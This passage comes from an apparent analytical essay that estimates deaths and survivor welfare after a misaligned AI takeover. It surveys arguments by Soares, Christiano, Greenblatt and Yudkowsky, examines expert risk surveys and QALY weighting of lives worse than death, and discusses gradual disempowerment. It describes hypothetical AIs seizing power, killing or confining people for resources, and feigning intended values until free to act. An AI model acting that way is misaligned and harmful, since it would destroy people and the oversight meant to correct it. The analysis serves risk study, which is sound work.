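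Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so estimates of how many people would survive one rest on arguments about what such an AI would want and what it would give up by sparing people. Both sides of the debate expect an AI with complete power and no concern for people to kill everyone. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have a little concern for people, and about whether that would be enough for it to spare them.

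### What sparing people would cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that nearly everyone would die. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on building superintelligence. Soares gave the basic argument that an AI would kill nearly everyone in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). An indifferent AI could enclose the Sun to collect all its energy, which would freeze Earth. It could also burn the biosphere as fuel. And people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival, and the AI could prevent that more easily by killing them than by watching them forever.

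Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. He agreed that rapid industrial growth could wreck the human habitat. But he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly because keeping Earth liveable would slow its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on protecting the environment or on treating fictional characters well. Another commenter responded to the point about rivals by saying that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and still use far less than a trillionth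 of its resources.

Christiano thinks people are more likely to die for other reasons. AI systems at war with each other might be unable to spare even a few days, because one of them could lose a large share of the total by waiting. A fairly weak AI might be able to win only by killing people or carrying out threats against them. Or an AI might have a particular goal that people could not survive, such as turning Earth into a data centre.

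### Why an AI might want people alive

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online post, argues that survival without power is a likely outcome for humanity. Training on human writing, or alignment work that only partly succeeds, might leave an AI with about as much concern for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

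In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) also suggests that training may be unlikely to produce the AI pessimists often imagine, which learns human values but misses one entirely, such as the dislike of boredom. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child drawing from memory might do but image generators trained on many faces hardly ever do. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its values might be no further from ours than one person's are from another's. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI can know what people value without sharing those values. Grace allows for this, noting that a system might pretend to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own.

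Most of Grace's other arguments are about whether a takeover would happen at all. Many AI systems may have only short-term goals, and for most goals, taking over the universe would require far too much effort to be a sensible first step. An AI trying to raise Amazon's market share, for example, would probably do better by selling things. These arguments are reasons to lower the probability of catastrophe, but they don't show how many people would survive one, although Bostrom cites the essay on that point.

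An AI might also keep people alive for what it could get in exchange. Yudkowsky rejects the simplest version, in which people themselves trade with the AI. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both continue to exist, and when cars replaced horses, many horses were worth less than their feed. In more speculative versions, the AI deals with aliens, who might someday pay for living humans or trust an AI more if it hadn't killed its makers. One commenter compares this to spending a dollar a year to keep an inherited work of art in case a collector wants it.

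Christiano gives weight to bargains of this kind, and so does Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates follow. These bargains include "acausal" trade, in which an AI cooperates with distant minds that it can predict but never contact, and cases where the AI suspects it is in a simulation that will reward kindness. Bostrom excludes all of this from his paper as arcane, yet he cites both writers when he says that people might survive misaligned AI. A calculation that excludes these bargains should also exclude anyone who would survive only because of them. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt says how many people that would be.

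### An estimate of the deaths

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt 2025), from Redwood Research, gives the most detailed estimate. If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt starts from the same small sacrifice: sparing people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to accept this, whether because of its own preferences or through trade. But he sees a 20% chance that slight motivation isn't enough. The AI may be too impatient to wait a month, or several AIs may be racing each other and unable to agree to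 slow down. The AI may also never get around to it, as human organisations tend to neglect tiny priorities even when they are easy to act on. That leaves about a 70% chance that an AI is slightly motivated to spare people and does so. Greenblatt raises this a little because the AI might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
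|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

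He expects about 35% of people to die in the 75% of takeovers that don't end in extinction. These takeovers account for about half of the total expected deaths, and extinction accounts for the other half.

These figures need some care in a calculation about living people. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI changes them against their will into extremely different people, or in a way they would consider at least as bad as death. An AI that rewired everyone to adore it would therefore count as having killed everyone. Some of the people he counts as dead would still have experiences, possibly terrible ones, so zero may be the wrong value for their remaining lives. He also counts extinctions that take up to 300 years, so people alive at the takeover might live for decades more, whereas Bostrom's model assumes they die at once.

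One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI cares even a little at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. On that view nearly everybody dies, and the quality of the survivors' lives barely affects the best launch date. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements here shouldn't change what people do, since even a takeover without extinction would leave humans powerless and probably make the long-run future much worse. Christiano and Soares say they haven't thought about the question much because they care mainly about civilisation's future. That is reasonable, but it means the people best placed to estimate the number of survivors had little reason to try hard, and a pace calculation for living people depends heavily on that number.

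### Whether slight concern is enough

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the hopeful argument. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for human welfare just because its training data mentions it. Even if it did, they argue, the preference would be one among millions, and the others would distort it. People who love nature might still remove the parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change humans in some ways.

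Yudkowsky and Soares add that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their kindness, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might copy people's brains into a computer and leave them alone, and the first to master the new environment would become permanent dictators. They offer these as illustrations, but predict that an AI would never start down this path.

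In most of their examples, though, some people survive. If they are right that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, the result may be one of the near misses that cousin_it feared. That is a reason to lower D, but only sometimes a reason to expect more deaths. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays complained that Christiano and his supporters talk about AI keeping people alive but hardly mention fates worse than death.

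An AI's concern for humanity might not save the people alive now, either. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author concedes that a sufficiently stingy AI could keep only genetic data and the contents of the internet, and recreate humanity when convenient. That might save most of what matters on an impersonal view, but not on the person-affecting view, because eight billion people would die.

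### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) responds to the common optimistic argument that space is so large that a superintelligence could easily leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault to send you $77 just because he is rich. That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of his $170 billion, the same fraction of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts.

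Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is 0.06% of $170 billion and over a million times the $77 in the analogy. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends money on what he cares about. If he gave out $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

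Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault works against anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, and he says that is all he meant it to do. It doesn't work against Christiano, whose argument starts from the AI having some concern for people. Humanity is also a less arbitrary recipient than a stranger asking for money, because it built the AI and is asking to keep something it already has. A reader proposed the fairer test of whether Arnault would pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. He probably would, but he is human, so we can't infer much about an AI from this until we know how much human concern it has absorbed.

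The analogy has another flaw, and this one favours the pessimists. Arnault would barely notice the loss of $77, because each extra dollar matters less to someone so rich. An AI might not value resources that way. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the reachable universe at about four billion galaxies, so a billionth of it is four galaxies. If an AI wants as many of something as possible, the last four galaxies are worth as much to it as the first four, and a slight fondness for people may not outweigh them. Slight concern is a good reason to expect survival only if extra resources matter less to the AI's other goals as it gains more, or if sparing people takes much less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

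### What surveys of experts measure

The best-known survey figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace led in 2016 and each year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of these researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

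The survey's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American that he declined because many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The respondents may also not have thought much about what happens after a takeover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

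For a calculation about deaths, the survey question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Three researchers could each answer 10% while expecting very different outcomes. One expects AI to kill everyone, another expects it to keep everyone powerless but comfortable for 1,400 years, and the third expects 1,400 years of misery at a weight of −1. In the extended model, their answers are equivalent to death-only risks of 10%, zero and 20%. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because someone who expects a comfortable life without power might not think it severe enough to count.

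Later writers often treat the question as if it asked only about extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk", although the survey question also covered disempowerment. It also lists well-known individuals' estimates, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that people use "doom" to mean anything from extinction to permanent disempowerment.

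No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate the two outcomes. The Harvard study that reports the 2023 figures asked the audience of a public event a version of the same combined question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend an event on AI risk are not typical. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the question word for word to AI models, which were presumably trained on much of what people write about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers much smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

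The choice of risk figure can decide whether Bostrom's formula recommends waiting. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% today and Greenblatt is right about the deaths. The chance of extinction is then 5%, and the expected share of humanity killed is 10%. With the actual 2025 death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the formula recommends waiting eleven years if the risk is set at 20%, four and a half years at 10%, and not waiting at 5%. Using 10% or 5% assumes that every survivor gets 1,400 good years, and using 5% assumes the same even for people killed in takeovers that fall short of extinction.

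A survey's answer also can't simply be multiplied by Greenblatt's 50%. The survey question covers any disaster that AI advances cause, including a dictatorship whose rulers control the AI, while Greenblatt's estimate applies only to AI systems that no human group controls. A larger share of people might survive a dictatorship, because dictators have usually wanted subjects.

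## How lives worse than death are measured

The examples so far give each year of a miserable survivor's life a weight of −1, so that it cancels out one year in full health. Health economists use −1 as the bottom of their scale mostly for practical reasons, not because they found that life can get no worse. Whether −1 suits people who live through an AI catastrophe depends on where such weights come from.

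### Trading years for health

Many national surveys get their weights from the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life, rather than risk death, for better health. The interviewer asks the participant to compare living ten years with certain health problems to living x years in full health, with death at the end of both. The interviewer changes x until the participant finds the two lives equally good. The weight of the health problems is then x/10.

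Suppose the problems are moderate pain and difficulty walking. A participant prefers nine healthy years to ten years with these problems, but prefers the ten years to five healthy ones. At seven healthy years she has no preference, so the weight is 7/10, or 0.7.

This procedure fails if she would rather die at once than spend ten years in the condition, because she then has no healthy years left to give up. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, gave such participants another ten. The bad life now starts with ten years in full health, and ten years with the health problems follow. The alternative is still x years in full health and then death. Suppose she finds the two equally good when x is six, meaning that she would give up four good years to avoid ten bad ones. If w is the weight of the condition, then

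10 + 10w = 6

so w is −0.4. The equation assumes that the good years don't change how bad the later ones are. Both versions of the task also assume that people trade in proportion, so that someone who would give up three years out of ten would give up thirty out of a hundred.

Researchers often use the EQ-5D questionnaire to describe health problems. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 possible health states. Interviewers ask people to value some of these states, and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model. The resulting list of weights is called a country's value set.

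Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues (2026) present the current British value set in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. It draws on interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 health states. Its lowest weight is −0.567, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the health economics society ISPOR. The lowest weight in the previous set, from the 1990s, was −0.594. NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to pay for, adopted the new set in August 2026, according to Lamb (2026) in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

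Somebody in the worst EQ-5D state can't walk about, wash, dress or do any of their usual activities, and has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. At the British weight, 1,400 years in this state would come to −794 QALYs. The earlier examples used a weight of −1, which is worse than the average British rating of this state.

But averages hide a lot of disagreement. Janssen and colleagues tried their method on 121 people in Rotterdam. The worst of the ten states they used, which was nearly as bad as the worst on the questionnaire, had an average weight of only −0.104. Yet the answers clustered at 0 and −1. At least half of the participants didn't rate the state below death, while others would have given up every healthy year on offer to avoid it.

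The weights also depend on the questionnaire and the interview method. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) compares the two British sets, whose lowest values are similar. The average weight across all possible states was 0.137 in the old set and is 0.322 in the new one. Rerunning 39 past decisions about treatments with the new weights lowered the estimated benefit of treatments that improve life without extending it by an average of 37.5%, and raised that of cancer treatments by 12.5%. Since two measurements of ordinary illness in one country can differ this much, any weight for servitude is likely to be imprecise.

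### Why the scale stops at −1

In the task for states worse than death, the participant can give up as many as ten good years to avoid ten bad ones. A participant who gives up all ten good years gives the condition a weight of (0 − 10)/10, or −1, which is the lowest weight the task allows, however awful they find the condition.

The lowest possible weight depends on the ratio of good years to bad ones. In an earlier study in four countries, participants had ten healthy years to give up and five bad ones to avoid, so the limit was −2. In that study, about 11% of answers for one very bad state, which Janssen and colleagues later used in Rotterdam, were below −1. Some of these people might have gone below −2 if the task had let them. But participants in these studies also tended to give up more time when they had more to give up, even to avoid conditions that clearly weren't severe, so some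 of the low weights reflect the design of the question more than the severity of the condition.

Older surveys allowed much lower weights. Participants chose between dying immediately and living for ten years, at first with the health problems and then in full health. If a participant would accept six months of illness only when nine and a half healthy years followed, the weight was −9.5/0.5, or −19. A few answers like this can dominate an average, and researchers compressed them into a scale that ended at −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues call arbitrary. According to *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation*, the older surveys also used such different procedures for states worse than death and states better than death that the positive and negative weights may not belong on one scale. A weight of −19 therefore doesn't reliably mean that the condition is nineteen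 times as bad as full health is good.

Health services can mostly tolerate this uncertainty. *Drop Dead* (2020), from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, argues that a gain in QALYs can be calculated without knowing which states are worse than being dead. A treatment that raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from −0.3 to 0.2 gains half a QALY a year, and so does one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.7. A pace calculation can't avoid the question, because death is one of the outcomes it compares. The sign of D depends on whether the survivors' lives are better or worse than being dead.

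### States that people rate below death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to compare various conditions with death. The five-point scale ran from "worse than death" through "neither better nor worse" to "much better than death". The answers varied widely. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a health economics centre at the university, Rubin reports that a large proportion rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine, being unable to leave bed, or constant confusion as equal to or worse than death. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, adds feeding tubes and needing care from others to the conditions that most seriously ill patients rate as equal to or worse than death.

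These conditions are far milder than torture, and millions of people live with them. Pain is not on the list. They all involve dependence and loss of control over one's body or mind, which suggests that many people would find some kinds of powerlessness very bad even without cruelty.

Whether people consider a state worse than death depends on circumstances as well as symptoms. In *Does context matter?*, researchers asked people in Australia, Ireland and the UK to choose between combinations of health problems from the EQ-5D questionnaire. Australians' choices put 15.5% of the possible states below death when the descriptions gave only the problems, and 32.5% when they added that the person had three months to live and little support. The share rose from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the UK. Since the symptoms were the same, the increases came from the person's prospects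 and lack of help. Captives of a hostile AI might have plenty of time left, but they would have little else to reassure them.

Some of the lowest ratings can't be about suffering. Several surveys have found that people, including doctors, consider a persistent vegetative state worse than death, although a patient in one presumably feels nothing. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* warns against taking this literally, because people who call a condition worse than death may be expressing horror or thinking of the family, rather than saying that the patient would rather be dead. It also reports that people rated a chronic minimally conscious state, in which some awareness remains, as even worse than a vegetative state.

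### Why these ratings may be too pessimistic

Most of Rubin's patients were imagining conditions they didn't have. Someone who thinks about incontinence in isolation may forget what else would fill their days, a mistake psychologists call the focusing effect. People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, and often adapt to things they expected to find intolerable. CHIBE therefore advises caution about the ratings but doesn't dismiss them. The British weights have the same weakness, because they come from members of the public who imagined themselves in poor health, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out.

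People also change their minds about which conditions are worse than death. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary from a US government health agency, describes a study in which 50 elderly people answered questionnaires twice, 5 to 16 months apart. Their views about these conditions were only moderately stable, so someone may rate a condition as worse than death today and better than death six months later.

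The best evidence that outsiders underrate life in poor health comes from patients themselves. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) used the time trade-off with 414 patients at four medical centres. On average, patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. Only 31% called their quality of life excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month of the year to be in excellent health. The surrogates who would have made decisions for them often misjudged their answers, and a fifth of all surrogates guessed too low by three months or more. Patients still alive a year later were slightly less willing to give up time than before.

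Bostrom cites this study against the idea that life past seventy adds little, and it supports him on that point. It is weaker evidence about terrible lives, because the patients had to be well enough to understand the interview and the follow-up could include only survivors. Even so, 6% would have exchanged the whole year for two weeks or less in excellent health. Other surveys of older people have found more willingness to trade time for health. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, report that a national sample of older Americans valued ten years in imperfect health at 6.86 years in perfect health.

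Weights that come from healthy people are probably too low for survivors who are frail, poor or dependent on others. Nobody has shown that people adapt to constant severe pain, or to a jailer who wants them to suffer, as they do to these conditions. An AI, unlike a hospital, could also alter people's minds directly so that they reported being happy, which would make their answers poor evidence of how good their lives were.

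### From illness to captivity

The EQ-5D would miss most of what is bad about captivity. A healthy prisoner in a locked cell can truthfully report that he has no pain and no problems with walking about, washing or dressing. If he isn't anxious or depressed either, only the question about usual activities can lower his score. A slave who works all day might not lose points on that question either.

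The time trade-off could also be used for harms other than illness. An interviewer could describe a labour camp and ask how many years of free life a participant would give up to avoid ten years in it. But national value sets contain no weights for harms like this, so anyone who needs one for D has to guess.

Weights are harder to apply to lives lasting centuries, because the standard task covers ten years and earlier studies used anything from a month to thirty years. Applying them to a 1,400-year life means assuming that someone who would give up three years out of ten would also give up 420 out of 1,400. Some people don't trade in proportion even over ordinary lifespans. They would accept a condition for a few months but would rather die than have it for many years. Health economists call the longest period they would accept the maximal endurable time. A weight from a ten-year task is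 too high for these people if life lasts centuries, but too low for people who would get used to the condition after a difficult first decade.

For extreme suffering, a floor of −1 looks far too mild. Someone who gave torture that weight would be indifferent between dying now and living two more years, one under torture and one in full health. Most people would presumably rather die, and many would still choose death if ten good years followed the year of torture, which implies a weight below −10. In the earlier mixture of catastrophes, 5% left people in misery for 1,400 years. At a weight of −10, these would contribute −700 QALYs to D, compared with −70 at a weight of −1, and would lengthen the best wait by nearly four years instead of about four months.

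Answers to imaginary questions about torture are weak evidence for a number that matters so much. Without a lower limit, a tiny chance of extreme suffering could also outweigh everything else in the calculation. But Bostrom's model has no upper limit, and he considers what would happen if life after a successful launch were 1,000 or 10,000 times as good as life now. Such lives can't fit on a scale that ends at full health, and someone who extends the top of the scale to include them has no good reason to keep the bottom at −1.

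### The freedom to refuse further life

Negative weights make sense only for people who can't or wouldn't end their own lives. The participant in the earlier example gave up four of her ten healthy years to avoid the ten years of illness that followed. If she had expected to be able to end her life peacefully when the illness began, and had been willing to, she would have had no reason to give up any healthy years, because she could have lived all ten and still avoided the illness. Her answer of −0.4 describes how bad the condition is for someone who has to live through it.

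A hospital patient who would rather die than depend on a breathing machine can usually refuse it, and can often put the refusal in writing in advance. A captor can take this choice away, and death then no longer limits how bad the captive's life can get. Captors have never needed advanced technology to do this. British prisons force-fed suffragettes on hunger strike, and the US military force-fed detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

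Even someone who is free to die may reasonably endure years that are worse than death if she hopes for good years afterward. Suppose each year of captivity has a weight of −0.5, and a captive believes she has a 5% chance of eventual release into 1,400 good years. That chance is worth 70 QALYs to her, so she should be willing to endure up to 140 years of captivity for it. If release would bring only 40 good years, she should endure no more than four. Life extension therefore gives people a much stronger reason to stay alive through such periods.

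If her estimate is right, the expected value of her life stays above zero for as long as she chooses to continue, and people like her don't make D negative, though nineteen out of twenty of them will still suffer for nothing. If she is too hopeful, perhaps because her captors encourage it, the expected value can be well below zero even though she is free to die at any time.

### Measures that include control

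Some questionnaires cover more than health. The best known are the ICECAP measures, which British health economists developed from Amartya Sen's idea that a person's welfare depends on what they are able to do and be. The version for adults covers stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. The version for older people includes an item called control, which measures how independent they are able to be.

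The healthy prisoner would score much lower on ICECAP than on the EQ-5D, which hardly registers a loss of freedom. He would lose most of his score for autonomy and probably some for attachment, achievement and enjoyment. But zero on the ICECAP scale means having no capability of any kind, and its designers also place the dead at zero. ICECAP therefore can't score a prisoner under torture meaningfully below someone who has died, whereas the EQ-5D allows for lives worse than death.

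Its questions about autonomy also concern personal independence, such as being able to manage one's own life. If an AI made every decision about their society but left people to spend their days as they liked, they might truthfully report that they were completely independent. Neither questionnaire can show whether they would have lost something important. Researchers could at least use a time trade-off to estimate how much people think they would lose, by asking how many years of comfort under such an AI they would give up to live in a society that people still governed.

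## Comfortable lives without control

Suppose that AI systems take all power from people and then treat them well. Everyone has a home, friends, good medicine and plenty to do. On a health questionnaire, these people would score close to 1. If they also lived for 1,400 years, D would be nearly as high as C, and the takeover would hardly count as a catastrophe when measured in QALYs.

Many people would still feel that something had gone badly wrong, but they could have different losses in mind. People might lose control over their own lives, such as where they live, whom they live with and what they do all day. They might keep that control but lose any say in collective decisions, such as what the laws are. Or they might lose their share of long-run resources, the energy and matter of other stars and galaxies, which the AI systems would keep for themselves. People can suffer one of these losses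 without the others. A conscript in a democracy can vote but has little control over his daily routine, while a shopkeeper under a dictator who rarely interferes may run his own life with no say in politics.

### Kinds of disempowerment

Philosophers distinguish power over other people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, points out that only power over others has to come at somebody's expense. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. An AI could therefore become enormously powerful without making anyone less able to run their own life. Whether people lose that ability depends on how the AI gets its power and how it uses it.

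Bales describes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. (A good basketball coach's power over how the team trains is legitimate, because the players agree to it and benefit from it.) Incapacitation means people can no longer build good day-to-day lives, because they can't get food and shelter, form friendships or find anything meaningful to do. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation.

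Incapacitation is close to losing control over one's own life, while disenfranchisement covers the loss of both a say in collective decisions and resources. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People have no say in almost everything that happens, although their own lives may be excellent. Bales grants that some would not call this disempowerment, and mostly sets aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be.

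An AI has little reason to run people's lives if its goals are narrow, such as advising on a single share trade within the next minute. An AI whose goal is always to get more of something might make people work as much as possible, or repress them because even slight interference would hinder that goal. But it would also need to be in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. A superintelligence far beyond that zone would gain almost nothing by ordering people about. It might still take the resources they live on, but if it left them enough, they could keep control of their own lives while losing their influence over civilisation. Comfortable disempowerment is therefore at least a coherent possibility.

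### Losing power without a takeover

People could lose power even if AI systems never seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could give it away gradually, through steps that each make sense to whoever takes them.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. They argue that if AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages will stop being the main way that money reaches households, and firms that insist on human oversight will lose business to firms that don't.

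Governments would change for similar reasons. States funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens than states funded by taxes, and a state funded by the profits of AI companies would be in much the same position. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated forces might never refuse. Elections could continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

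People could also lose control of their culture. Ideologies that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with their followers, but AI systems could keep spreading one however many people it harmed. AI systems might also get so good at holding people's attention that they could reliably override people's judgement. People would then lose some control over their own lives without anyone forcing them to do anything.

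Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties with one another than ever, yet remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

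Governments could protect people's incomes by taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

In this scenario, every AI system may be doing what its users asked. Bostrom's model would count the launch as a success and assign everyone 1,400 good years, even if people lost their power in the decades that followed. Some of the harm therefore belongs in C, the value of success, as well as in D.

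### Whether the comfort would last

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects the comfort to last. He argues that animals on factory farms and conquered peoples suffer because others get something out of using them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no such reason to keep them in bad conditions. Once it had set some resources aside for humanity, turning them into a good place to live would take very little extra effort. Nesov concludes that the real harm of disempowerment is the loss of resources people could otherwise have had. With so little matter to compute with, they could not grow into minds as capable as the AIs in charge, and they would run short of energy sooner after the stars had burned out.

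One commenter thought this outcome required the AIs' concern for people to fall within a narrow range. With slightly less concern, the AIs would let people die out, and with slightly more, they would share power with them. But the range may be wide if Nesov is right about the resources involved, since the AIs would need very little concern to keep people comfortable and a great deal to give them a large part of the universe.

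Matthew Barnett, who bases his case for rapid AI development on the interests of living people, also distinguishes power from comfort. He objects to people being impoverished or oppressed, but he accepts a future in which they receive only a small share of the world's income, provided that their living standards are high. For example, if the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of it fell to 1%, they would still be ten times as rich as they are now.

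Some resources don't grow with the economy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive while almost everything else became cheap. People might have endless entertainment, and drugs that reliably put them in a good mood, but not enough to eat. Owning capital might not protect them. English landowners were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs, and people who can't defend their property may not keep it. Kulveit and colleagues cite several forecasts, including one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He thought the last deaths would most likely come in the 2040s.

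Nesov is partly discussing a different period from Kulveit and colleagues. Nesov describes a mature superintelligence that has decided to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a long transition in which many AI systems compete and no one has settled what will happen to people. Someone alive today would have to get through that transition to enjoy the comfort Nesov describes.

Suppose, in the extended model, that survivors live in full comfort but face a 1% chance each year that the arrangement collapses and kills them. Their life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to about 93. With a 0.1% annual chance of collapse, it is about 580. Both outcomes are much worse than a successful launch but better than the 40 years expected from never launching, and their value is well above zero.

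Deprivation would make D negative only if it were very bad and lasted a long time. Poverty is unlikely to cause this, because people who can't afford food won't get medicine that keeps them alive for centuries. They would die, and after that they would count as zero. Rulers who want their subjects to suffer, however, might keep them alive.

### Whether losing control lowers wellbeing

All this assumes that a comfortable year is worth as much without power as with it. Whether that is right depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* does.

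Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering matter. On their view, losing control is bad only if it makes people feel worse. An AI that kept its subjects happy would have taken nothing of value from them, and if it relieved them of worry about politics and money, they might be better off than before.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against hedonism. The machine gives its users whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making friends, and they believe it is all real. Hedonism implies that plugging in would make most people's lives better, yet most people recoil from the idea. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), this is mainly because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Some might refuse because other people need them, so the institute suggests imagining that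 you are the last person alive and have no duties to anyone.

The standard reply to Nozick is that people refuse to enter the machine because they prefer what they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave for a real life unlike the one they knew. Only about half chose to leave. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick's example suggests, nearly all of them would have left. People who find the idea of a world run by AI repugnant might likewise be reluctant to leave it after living there for fifty years. But the reply weakens Nozick's argument without refuting it, because about half of the students would have given up everything familiar for something real.

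The machine is also an imperfect comparison for life under a kind AI. Someone living comfortably under its rule could have real friends, real children and a garden that really needs weeding. They would lack control, but a person can care about reality without caring about control. The comparison fits better if the AI lets people believe they still govern themselves.

Desire theories say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever feel satisfied. Jan Kulveit's complaint that QALYs leave out much of what people want fits naturally with these theories. Even if Bostrom is right that AI could help people understand the world, someone who wants a part in running it would lose something. How much they would lose depends on how strongly they want it, which varies from people who think about politics all day to people who would rather never hear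 of it again.

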